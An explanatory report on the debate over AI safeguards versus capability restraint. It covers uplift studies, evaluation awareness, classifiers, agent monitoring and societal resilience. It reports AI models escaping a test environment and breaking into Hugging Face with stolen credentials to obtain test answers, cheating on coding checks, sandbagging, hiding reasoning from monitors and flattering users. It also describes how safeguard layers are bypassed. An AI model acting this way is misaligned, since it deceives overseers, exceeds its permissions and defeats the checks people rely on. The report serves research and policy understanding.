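# AI safeguards or limits on AI capabilities: which should come first?

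## What does it mean to put safeguards before limits on AI?

People who want to lower the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can take two broad approaches. They can build safeguards, which reduce the expected harm from AI at a given level of capability. Examples include testing, monitoring, safer training, security against theft and society's defences. Or they can work for capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the growth of what AI systems can do. Many people in the debate want some of both, but they disagree about which should get the next dollar of funding and whether either is much use without the other.

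### Frontier models and what makes them stronger

The debate centres on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now. Frontier models learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many different jobs, from answering questions to writing software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can compete.

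*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". In training, developers run a learning algorithm over the data on thousands of specialised chips, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, until the model performs well. With more compute, they can train a larger model on more data, and performance rises fairly predictably with compute. Research also improves performance, because a better algorithm gets more capability out of the same chips. The Transformer, a 2017 design, greatly improved efficiency and was developed with about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had used. Lately developers have also made large gains by training models further after the initial stage and by letting them compute for longer before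 answering.

All of this is capability research, which enables AI systems to do more. Safety research creates or tests safeguards. AI systems now do part of the capability research themselves. If they come to build stronger systems that then build even stronger ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that by June 2026 Claude was writing the large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase.

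### What can go wrong

Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with AI. Criminals already use AI for scams and blackmail, and state-associated attackers use it in cyber operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

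Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, and this can happen without anyone meaning harm. OpenAI disclosed a case in the summer of 2026. According to Nolan, two of the company's models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

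Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The Hugging Face break-in did not go that far, since the company's staff detected and contained it. In February 2026 the international report still judged that current systems lacked the abilities for such a scenario. But by September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, feared in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

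In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk of misuse depends partly on the safeguards that developers install and test. The risk of losing control depends partly on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Holding a model back is a small act of restraint, so the two priorities partly overlap.

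Developers' safeguards also have limited reach. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. These limits explain the interest in societal resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse, for instance through stronger critical infrastructure.

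### Carlsmith's three factors

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, distinguishes three "security factors" that are useful for sorting this work. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development brings. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

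A family at a lake needs the same abilities. Swimming lessons are safety progress, checking the depth is risk evaluation, and keeping the child in the shallows until the child can swim is capability restraint. For an AI company, the equivalents would be training a model to refuse requests for weapon designs, testing whether it could produce such a design, and delaying the next training run.

In Carlsmith's simplified model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built, and a safety range, which ends at the most powerful system it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, restraint holds back the frontier, and risk evaluation shows where both are.

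Carlsmith gives no formula, but the time left before capabilities outgrow safeguards can be calculated simply. If the capability frontier *C* grows by *c* a year and the end of the safety range *S* grows by a smaller amount *s*, the margin between them runs out after (*S* − *C*) / (*c* − *s*) years. With an invented margin of 6 units, *c* = 4 and *s* = 1, that is two years. Slowing capability growth from 4 to 2.5 doubles the time to four years, and so does speeding up safety progress from 1 to 2.5.

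So the model itself gives no reason to prefer safeguards to restraint. A preference has to rest on what each costs, whether anyone can bring it about, and what other effects it has. The two rates may also be linked. If nobody does safety research, *s* is zero and a slowdown only postpones the trouble. Safety research can itself raise *c*, an effect known as capability spillover.

Risk evaluation is a safeguard in the broad sense, but limits depend on it just as much, because without it nobody knows when to apply them. Limits vary in strength. A pause stops the training of stronger models, either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. Pacing slows capability growth without stopping it, so that safeguards can keep up.

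### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks*, written long before frontier AI models existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive. He doubted that bans would be enough, because somebody will probably develop any technology that promises large profits, and no ban can be fully enforced in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could destroy humanity. People can still affect how fast each technology develops and perhaps the sequence. Bostrom therefore advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, and called this differential technological development. In biology,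 it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

One can follow only half of Bostrom's advice. A foundation that funds better tests of AI models, and lets companies advance at their own speed, speeds up protection. A government that caps the size of training runs slows the danger, which gives ordinary safety work longer to catch up. A government that does both follows the advice in full.

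Bostrom's doubt about bans seems to favour putting safeguards first, but he was referring at least to technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Frontier AI needs thousands of advanced chips, and Sastry and colleagues describe the supply chain for those chips as extremely concentrated. A limit on AI might therefore be easier to enforce than the bans Bostrom had in mind. Some development would still escape it, because, as Carlsmith (2026) warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, progress in algorithms is much harder to monitor than access to chips.

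In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early, because it could help against other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) weighs that benefit against the value of delay. McAleese guessed that each extra year of alignment research would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence by about one percentage point, while asteroids, nuclear war and similar standing dangers would add only 0.003 points in the same year. Other new technologies, such as engineered viruses, could add far more. McAleese would slow those as well, and fund AI safety and biosafety in the meantime. The figures are very uncertain, as McAleese says, but they show why accepting Bostrom's principle does not settle whether to speed up AI or slow it down.

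### Four positions

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating four positions as two.

Some people want safeguards without limits, letting capabilities grow as fast as companies can manage. Among the heads of large AI companies, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta probably comes closest to this view. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), in September 2026 Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, when some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

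Others would put safeguards first and hold limits in reserve. Carlsmith calls preparing for such limits "building the brakes", which would give people the option of restraint in case stronger evidence shows that they need it. Carlsmith also thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would already be using a good deal of restraint. Someone who would hold limits in reserve and someone who rejects them altogether may well fund the same research today, but they would disagree about whether to impose limits if test results turned bad.

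Amodei wants limits that slow AI development now, so that developers have time to work on safeguards. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use it to advance alignment, but says that pacing does not mean halting training.

As Carlsmith understands their strategy, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, favour an indefinite global pause on AI, followed by work on enhancing human intelligence. The enhanced humans would then take up the alignment problem. The pause would be indefinite because nobody knows how long that would take. Amodei and the institute's leaders both want to slow AI down, but only Amodei expects today's researchers, working on today's models, to make good use of the time.

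### From the fringe to the boardroom

Until about 2022, most AI safety researchers avoided calls for a slowdown. Many worked for the companies building AI or were on good terms with them. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and former OpenAI safety researchers had founded Anthropic. They feared that a campaign against AI companies would do most damage to the ones that listened. Late in 2022, the researcher Katja Grace argued that the field had dismissed slowing down too quickly. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so using them to study alignment would have been like experimenting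 on bacteria to study human psychology.

In 2026 AI companies took up the idea. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Within seven weeks Amodei called for a slowdown, citing the Hugging Face break-in and the speed at which AI was now helping to build AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed his position within nine hours on 12 September. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and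 Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show that their position was a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season stunt.

### Who has to choose

Nobody gets to allocate the world's whole effort between safeguards and restraint. The real choices are smaller, and they belong to different people.

A donor can spend a grant on research into safer models or on the advocacy and treaty design that a slowdown would require. Researchers face a similar choice about their careers, and the advice they get conflicts sharply. Some advocates of restraint want the AI safety community to give up nearly all technical work and campaign for limits instead. Carlsmith disagrees, and thinks serious effort to learn how to make AI safe is worth it even if alignment turns out to be hard.

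An AI company's scarce resource is computing power, and the share it uses for safety research is called its safety compute. Moving chips from capability research to safety research advances safeguards and slows capabilities at the same time, at least within that company. It also costs money and may cause the company to fall behind its competitors. Altman has said that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs but are worth it.

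A slowdown would use a lot of the US government's political capital. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that President Trump has pushed back and that the White House does not want to lose its edge over China. Timing makes the choice harder, because acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

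## What would research on safer AI models consist of?

Competing companies and governments largely agree on which safety problems need research. The fullest shared list is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which followed a scientific meeting in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The document divides the field into assessing risks, developing safer systems, controlling systems in use, and societal resilience. Resilience got its own heading this year because incidents kept happening despite efforts to prevent them.

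Two other agendas are narrower. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out what the research funder Schmidt Sciences wants to support in 2026, mostly research into why models that behave well in training go wrong when conditions change. Misuse is not among its three aims, but it is central to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from about 2025. The institute is a government body that studies cyberattacks, crime, and chemical and biological dangers, and its staff test companies' safeguards by attacking them.

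All three agendas call for tests that still work when a model recognises them, and for ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. They differ on alignment. According to the Singapore Consensus, most alignment research today focuses on how models behave, because scientists know little about what coherent goals, if any, a model has. Schmidt Sciences wants methods that change what a model learns as well as what it says. The AI Security Institute is starting with honesty, and hopes to back it with mathematical proof.

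Making models safer requires using established methods as well as developing new ones. The Singapore contributors think established methods could probably have prevented some of the past year's incidents if developers had used them.

### Measuring what a model lets people do

Exams are the cheapest way to measure a dangerous capability. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. But a high score does not show that a novice with o3 could do a virologist's work. To test that, researchers run uplift studies, in which one group gets an AI model, another gets only the internet, and both attempt the same tasks. The uplift is the first group's success rate divided by the second's.

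AI models help novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them.

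The effect nearly vanished in a laboratory study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the frontier models of the time, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

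So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Values below 1 would mean that AI hindered people. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

Bad advice from the AI models explains part of the trial's result, which some readers had attributed to novices' lack of hands-on skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose materials before doing any lab work. The trial had counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly because the right materials were somewhere on their order forms, but only 29 used the right materials with the right method.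 Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in that advice, so the trial is poor evidence about the models on sale now.

It is also hard to turn an uplift figure into a risk estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely, which is a large increase in risk but much smaller than the uplift.

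Newer tests come closer to real research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had its model estimate which hypotheses each experiment would support. Because the results were unpublished, the model could not have memorised them. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can recreate specialised biology software from limited public information. If they can, keeping such software private offers little protection.

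None of these methods can show that a model is safe. A model may be capable of worse behaviour than any that testers find, and testers can miss behaviour that they are not looking for. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests failed to detect that GPT-4o agreed with users so readily that it affirmed some people's self-harm.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Testers assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but this assumption has become less reliable because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked during a task that someone might have inserted a sentence to see whether it was paying attention, and later models are much better at spotting tests.

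*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test. The questions that work best differ from model to model, so the researchers used a fifth of the data to pick a set for each one. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test, so four out of five gives 0.8.

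A model's performance is measured by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured the ability to recognise a test. A model with that ability may never consider the question unprompted, or may do so and behave the same anyway. But recognition has already made some results unreliable. When Apollo Research, an independent testing group, examined Claude 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often that the group said its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. The problem is not limited to frontier models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not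 One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models from seven families and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

Researchers who try to stop models from thinking about tests may learn little about safety if they only reduce the total number of times models mention them. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that a model can frame a test in several ways, and that its behaviour varies with the framing. For example, a model is more likely to comply with a request if it thinks the request is a test of its abilities.

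Developers can also build tests from real conversations. OpenAI takes recent ones, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Reviewers then count how often the new replies go wrong. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after GPT-5.4's release, this method had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a method that used deliberately difficult prompts.

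Li and colleagues found that the writing style of the model that produced a conversation affects whether other models treat the conversation as real, even after the last nine messages are regenerated. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models. OpenAI can do that easily, but an outside tester may have no such conversations.

A model could also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute plans to test for models that misbehave only after a certain date, only when they detect no sign of a test, or only very rarely. Rare misbehavior is hard to catch. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs on average, 1,000 test runs have less than a 10% chance of revealing it.

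### Specifying and training intended behaviour

Tests only find bad behaviour, and developers want models that behave well to begin with. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that describe how their models should act. In one common training method, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, people or another AI model rate them, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. Developers repeat this over many prompts.

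The ratings stand in for what people want, and they can be wrong. A chatbot trained to win users' approval learns to flatter them. A coding model trained to pass automatic checks may learn to cheat on them. Researchers have documented one that wrote "let's hack" before cheating. Schmidt Sciences calls this misspecification.

Correct ratings can also fit more than one kind of model, a problem Schmidt Sciences calls underspecification. Suppose a developer rewards honest answers and catches every lie during training. A model that never lies would get the same ratings as one that lies only when nobody can check, so the ratings don't determine which one the developer gets. Schmidt Sciences wants to study what makes training more likely to produce one than the other.

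Research on safer models has had mixed results. Frontier models make fewer false statements than they used to, according to the Singapore Consensus, but researchers have caught some being dishonest for strategic reasons. A model that learns to cheat in a small way may also become more inclined to misbehave in general. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists four papers on a newer technique for dealing with this, called "inoculation prompting". During training, researchers explicitly ask for the small misbehaviour, so that the model is following instructions when it cheats. They leave out the request when people use the model.

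It is hard to know whether any of this training has worked. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. If a model gets better test results after training but has also become much better at spotting tests, the improvement could come from a real change in its behavior or from recognizing that it is being tested.

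Training becomes harder when the model knows more than the people rating it. Researchers are working on "scalable oversight", methods that let weaker supervisors judge stronger systems. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which one is right. Researchers hope the person will find it easier to recognize a flaw that an opponent has pointed out than to find it alone.

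The AI Security Institute wants to use debate to make models honest. It is looking for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that if training has fully converged, the model must be honest in some defined sense. Experiments would then have to show that real training converges. A known obstacle is that a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument so convoluted that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it. The proofs must also hold even when judges make systematic mistakes. Honesty would still not be enough, because a model doing research can be honest and still be wrong.

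### Screening requests and answers

Even after training, a model will sometimes answer a request it should refuse. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate and usually smaller models that score each request, each answer or both for signs of danger. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or sends it for a closer look. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

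This trade-off is severe because dangerous requests are rare. If, for example, 100 out of 10 million requests were dangerous, a classifier that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would block 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless, and in biology many of those would come from students and scientists.

Screening also takes computing power, since the classifier has to run on every exchange. A classifier that needs a fifth as much computing power as the main model adds 20% to the total. A lighter first check can reduce that. If the first check adds 1% and passes one exchange in twenty to the full classifier, the average increase falls to 1% + (20% ÷ 20), or 2%, but anything that the first check misses never reaches the full classifier. The AI Security Institute wants future tests of safeguards to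 measure cost and inconvenience to users along with the catch rate.

Determined people can still get past AI safeguards. In one 2025 competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Developers have nevertheless made their safeguards take much more work to defeat, which matters when most would-be attackers have limited skill and patience. It is unclear how much this matters in biology. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the safeguards. Much of that information also has legitimate uses, so this does not show that nine in ten novices could get help with a weapon.

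A classifier that looks at one message at a time can miss a purpose that emerges only over weeks, so companies also review accounts afterwards. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic found and blocked this way. No law required Anthropic to do so. Reviewers have to distinguish dangerous users from safety testers and ordinary scientists, and someone with several accounts is harder to track.

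### Filtering and removing dangerous knowledge

Classifiers leave dangerous knowledge inside the model, but a developer can try to keep it out by filtering the training data. Software scans the documents and discards those on, say, methods for making biological weapons, and the developer trains the model on the rest.

The strongest evidence for filtering training data concerns open-weight models, whose users can switch off classifiers and train away refusals. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), whose work the Singapore Consensus highlights, filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data and then tried to teach the model that material. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning it as models given safeguards only after their main training.

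It is unclear which other capabilities developers can keep out of a model by filtering its training data. Knowledge of pathogens is found in a fairly distinct set of documents, but the ability to attack computers overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so a filter would probably have to remove much more useful material. A filter also has to work in many languages, and testing it can require retraining a whole model. Even then, someone can give the filtered model the missing documents and ask for help with them.

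Machine unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Researchers collect examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep, then adjust the weights so that it does worse on the first set but not on the second. This costs far less than retraining from scratch, but it often hides knowledge without erasing it. Even the best methods designed to resist tampering withstand only a few hundred steps of retraining by an attacker.

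These limitations matter a great deal because open-weight models are now only about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer ought to retrain a copy for harmful purposes and see what it can do, since other people will be free to try, but few developers do this. The AI Security Institute is still trying to establish whether there are any feasible solutions to the misuse of open-weight models.

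For now, filtering training data seems the best option for these models. Developers could also share filters without losing much competitive advantage, because none of them gains from having weapons protocols in its training data.

### Looking inside a model

Two models can give the same answers, one because it is honest and the other because it has detected that it is being tested. Researchers might be able to tell them apart through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

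One simple tool is the linear probe. Researchers run a model on two kinds of text, such as tests and real conversations, and record its internal activity as a long list of numbers, *a*. They then look for weights *w* that make the sum *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … high for one kind of text and low for the other. If the sum also separates texts that weren't used to find the weights, the model's activity carries information about the difference. To test whether the model uses that information, which the probe alone can't show, researchers shift the activity along *w* in either direction, which they call steering, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

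Probes and steering have given the clearest evidence so far about test recognition. Researchers have found signals of it inside several families of open-weight models, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that the signals persist when the text is rewritten and that steering can change them. In other studies, weakening such signals changed models' behavior on safety questions. A tester could weaken the signals to make a model treat a test as real. Some companies already use interpretability to supplement their alignment tests or to monitor running models.

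All three agendas express caution about how useful this work will be. The Singapore contributors think it is unclear whether the more elaborate methods work better than simple probes or just observing a model's behaviour. Schmidt Sciences wants to know when these methods offer an advantage over ordinary training, and the AI Security Institute insists on comparing the two approaches directly. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing practical results from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's activity into recognisable concepts, and gave research on them lower priority.

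### Monitoring agents

An AI agent can delete files or send money by itself, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. The AI Security Institute found leading models surprisingly compliant with malicious requests when they acted as agents, even without attempts to get around their safeguards. The same model is often more compliant as an agent than in a chat.

Oversight begins with giving the agent only the permissions its task requires and logging everything it does. A monitor, usually another AI model, scores the actions as they happen. The system blocks the worst ones and holds others, especially irreversible ones, until a person approves them. People also need a reliable way to stop the agent.

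Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, which gives a monitor a chance to notice a bad plan before the agent carries it out. By reading this reasoning, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was thinking about being tested in up to a third of some runs. But the written reasoning can leave out the real reason for a decision. For example, models have presented a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint they were not supposed to use. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Models that do not reason at length mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of them.

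Developers can also accidentally make a model's chain of thought useless for monitoring. If they penalise the model in training whenever its reasoning looks bad, it may learn to hide that reasoning and continue the behaviour. A developer who wants to keep the chain of thought useful has to avoid using it to improve the model's scores.

Human reviewers have limited time. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor flags one in a thousand, people must judge a thousand of them. Researchers do not know how well people would do this. Past studies have often used AI models in place of human reviewers, and the AI Security Institute wants experiments with people to see how their skill and the time they spend on each case affect what they catch.

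Companies are delegating more of the checking to AI, including checks on their own new models. According to the Singapore Consensus, nobody has verified that these overseers are themselves aligned. One proposal is to use an AI system that has no goals and takes no actions. It would only estimate the probability that an agent's next step breaks a safety rule, and steps that look too risky would be rejected. Its advocates think some versions could have mathematical limits on their error rate. Current methods cannot give such strong assurances for frontier models.

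### Four layers against one request

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several. Suppose somebody asks a closed model for help making a biological weapon. If the developer has filtered the training data, the model may lack the crucial knowledge. If it has the knowledge, its training may lead it to refuse. If it answers anyway, a classifier may block the answer. If the answer gets through, a review of the account may expose the person before they can use it.

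The table gives each layer an invented failure rate and divides the people who make such requests into a skilled fifth and everyone else.

| Layer | Fails for everyone, on average | Fails for the skilled fifth | Fails for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Training to refuse | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| Classifier | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| Review of accounts | 40% | 80% | 30% |
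| All four together | 0.4% if failures are independent | 17% | 0.03% |

If the layers fail independently, multiplying their average failure rates gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004. Only one in 250 succeeds, even though no single layer stops more than 90% of requests. Layered defence is attractive because safeguards combine in this way, so even a mediocre one is worth adding.

But the same skills help a person get past every layer. For the skilled fifth, the chance of getting past them all is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 17%. For the rest it is 0.03%. The success rate for the whole group is 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 0.03%, or about 3.5%, which is one request in 29. That is nearly nine times the first estimate, although each layer's average failure rate is the same. Almost all the successes come from the skilled fifth, who are also the people most likely to be able to use the help.

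Layers can also fail together when a developer builds the classifier from the same model that it guards, or trains both on the same examples. A request in an unusual language or a new area of biology may then confuse them both. Using one AI model to supervise another carries the same risk, and Schmidt Sciences asks which forms of oversight still work when the judges make correlated errors.

Testers can learn this only by sending the same attackers against the whole system and measuring what share get through every layer, rather than by testing each layer separately. The AI Security Institute has begun to study combined safeguards. The result still depends on whom the testers recruit, and a team of amateurs would produce a figure close to 0.03%.

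Most of the layers can be avoided or removed if the model is open-weight. A person who runs the model on their own computer faces no classifier or account review, and can train the model to stop refusing. The only remaining safeguard is the filtering of the training data, which fails half the time in this example.

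## What research would help society withstand AI failures and misuse?

Once a model's safeguards fail or someone removes them, society has to rely on other protections, such as patched software, careful DNA suppliers and hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack.

Societal resilience became the fourth pillar of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's consensus after malfunctions and a steep rise in misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and AI-made sexual abuse images. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work on resilience to complement efforts to change AI's capabilities.

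### What researchers want to build

In cybersecurity, the Singapore Consensus calls for AI tools that help defenders more than attackers and speed up patching software flaws, especially in critical infrastructure.

In biology, one proposal is for suppliers worldwide to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually need to buy DNA, and a supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works equally well whether the customer got advice from a closed AI model, an open one or a textbook. But screening is much less effective if some suppliers don't do it, because a buyer can go to them instead.

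Companies and governments also need to tell each other what has gone wrong. Competing aircraft manufacturers pool their accident data, and the Singapore contributors think AI developers could do the same. Sharing this data would probably be cheap. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which summarises a paper by the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others, lists incident response practices among the field's most cost-effective priorities.

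Investigators also want to know where a fake video or a harmful model came from. Developers can add a hidden watermark to a model's output, or attach a label recording the output's origin. They can also mark the model itself, so that investigators can recognise altered copies. These methods are useful even though people can defeat all of them. For content, the main obstacle is getting companies to agree on standards and build them into their products. Open-weight models are harder to deal with. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that users can run such a model without any labelling, or train the labelling out of it. Researchers still need to find out how well marks on a model survive further training.

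AI agents need identification too. If each agent carried a credential linking it to the person or company running it, websites could refuse unidentified agents and victims would know whom to hold responsible. Developers have converged more on identity credentials than on any other part of agent infrastructure. Compliance is patchy, though, and some popular agents ignore even the "robots.txt" files in which website owners state what automated visitors may do. Tools for detecting and remedying harm by agents are less mature.

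It is hard to know how much any of this improves resilience. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure a society's ability to cope with shocks from advanced AI. Such a measure could affect which models developers release. Tse and colleagues at the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI use societal resilience as one of four factors for judging how much harm an open-weight model might do, since the same model is less dangerous in a society that is ready for it.

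### The adaptation period

Defenders have a limited time to prepare for a new AI capability, from when it first appears at the frontier until anyone who wants it can have it. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

Although the best models keep getting more expensive to train, the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Keeping weapons advice from terrorists means restricting a fixed level of performance, so it gets harder every year. Toner compares this to nuclear weapons needing less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil of any large plot of land make its owner a suspect. Toner therefore favours briefly delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities and working intensely on defences in the meantime.

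Defenders get more time if developers delay the spread of a capability or testers forecast it earlier. If open-weight models trail the frontier by *L* months, forecasters give *w* months' warning, and defenders take *d* months to get started, defenders have *L* + *w* − *d* months to work. The Singapore Consensus puts *L* at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If defenders take one month to get started, they have two months with a three-month lag and no warning, and fourteen with a twelve-month lag and three months' warning.

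Some defences fit into the shorter period. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives two weeks as the average time to patch a severe flaw found by the company's model. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. The total is about 59 days. If open-weight models catch up after three months, this process finishes in time only for flaws that defenders find in the first month. A twelve-month lag extends that to the first ten months.

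Other defences take longer. Even with enormous public funding, the first Covid-19 vaccines received emergency authorisation about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Hospitals and water companies can take years to replace old computer systems. If the lag is three months, defenders will have to rely mostly on what they have already prepared.

The period may be longer for novices. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so well-resourced attackers benefit first. Toner thinks a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. The period could also vanish if somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

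### Project Glasswing

Software security is the best test so far of whether defenders can use a head start. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, AI models found under 20% at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, used to get mostly worthless reports of flaws from AI but now get many good ones.

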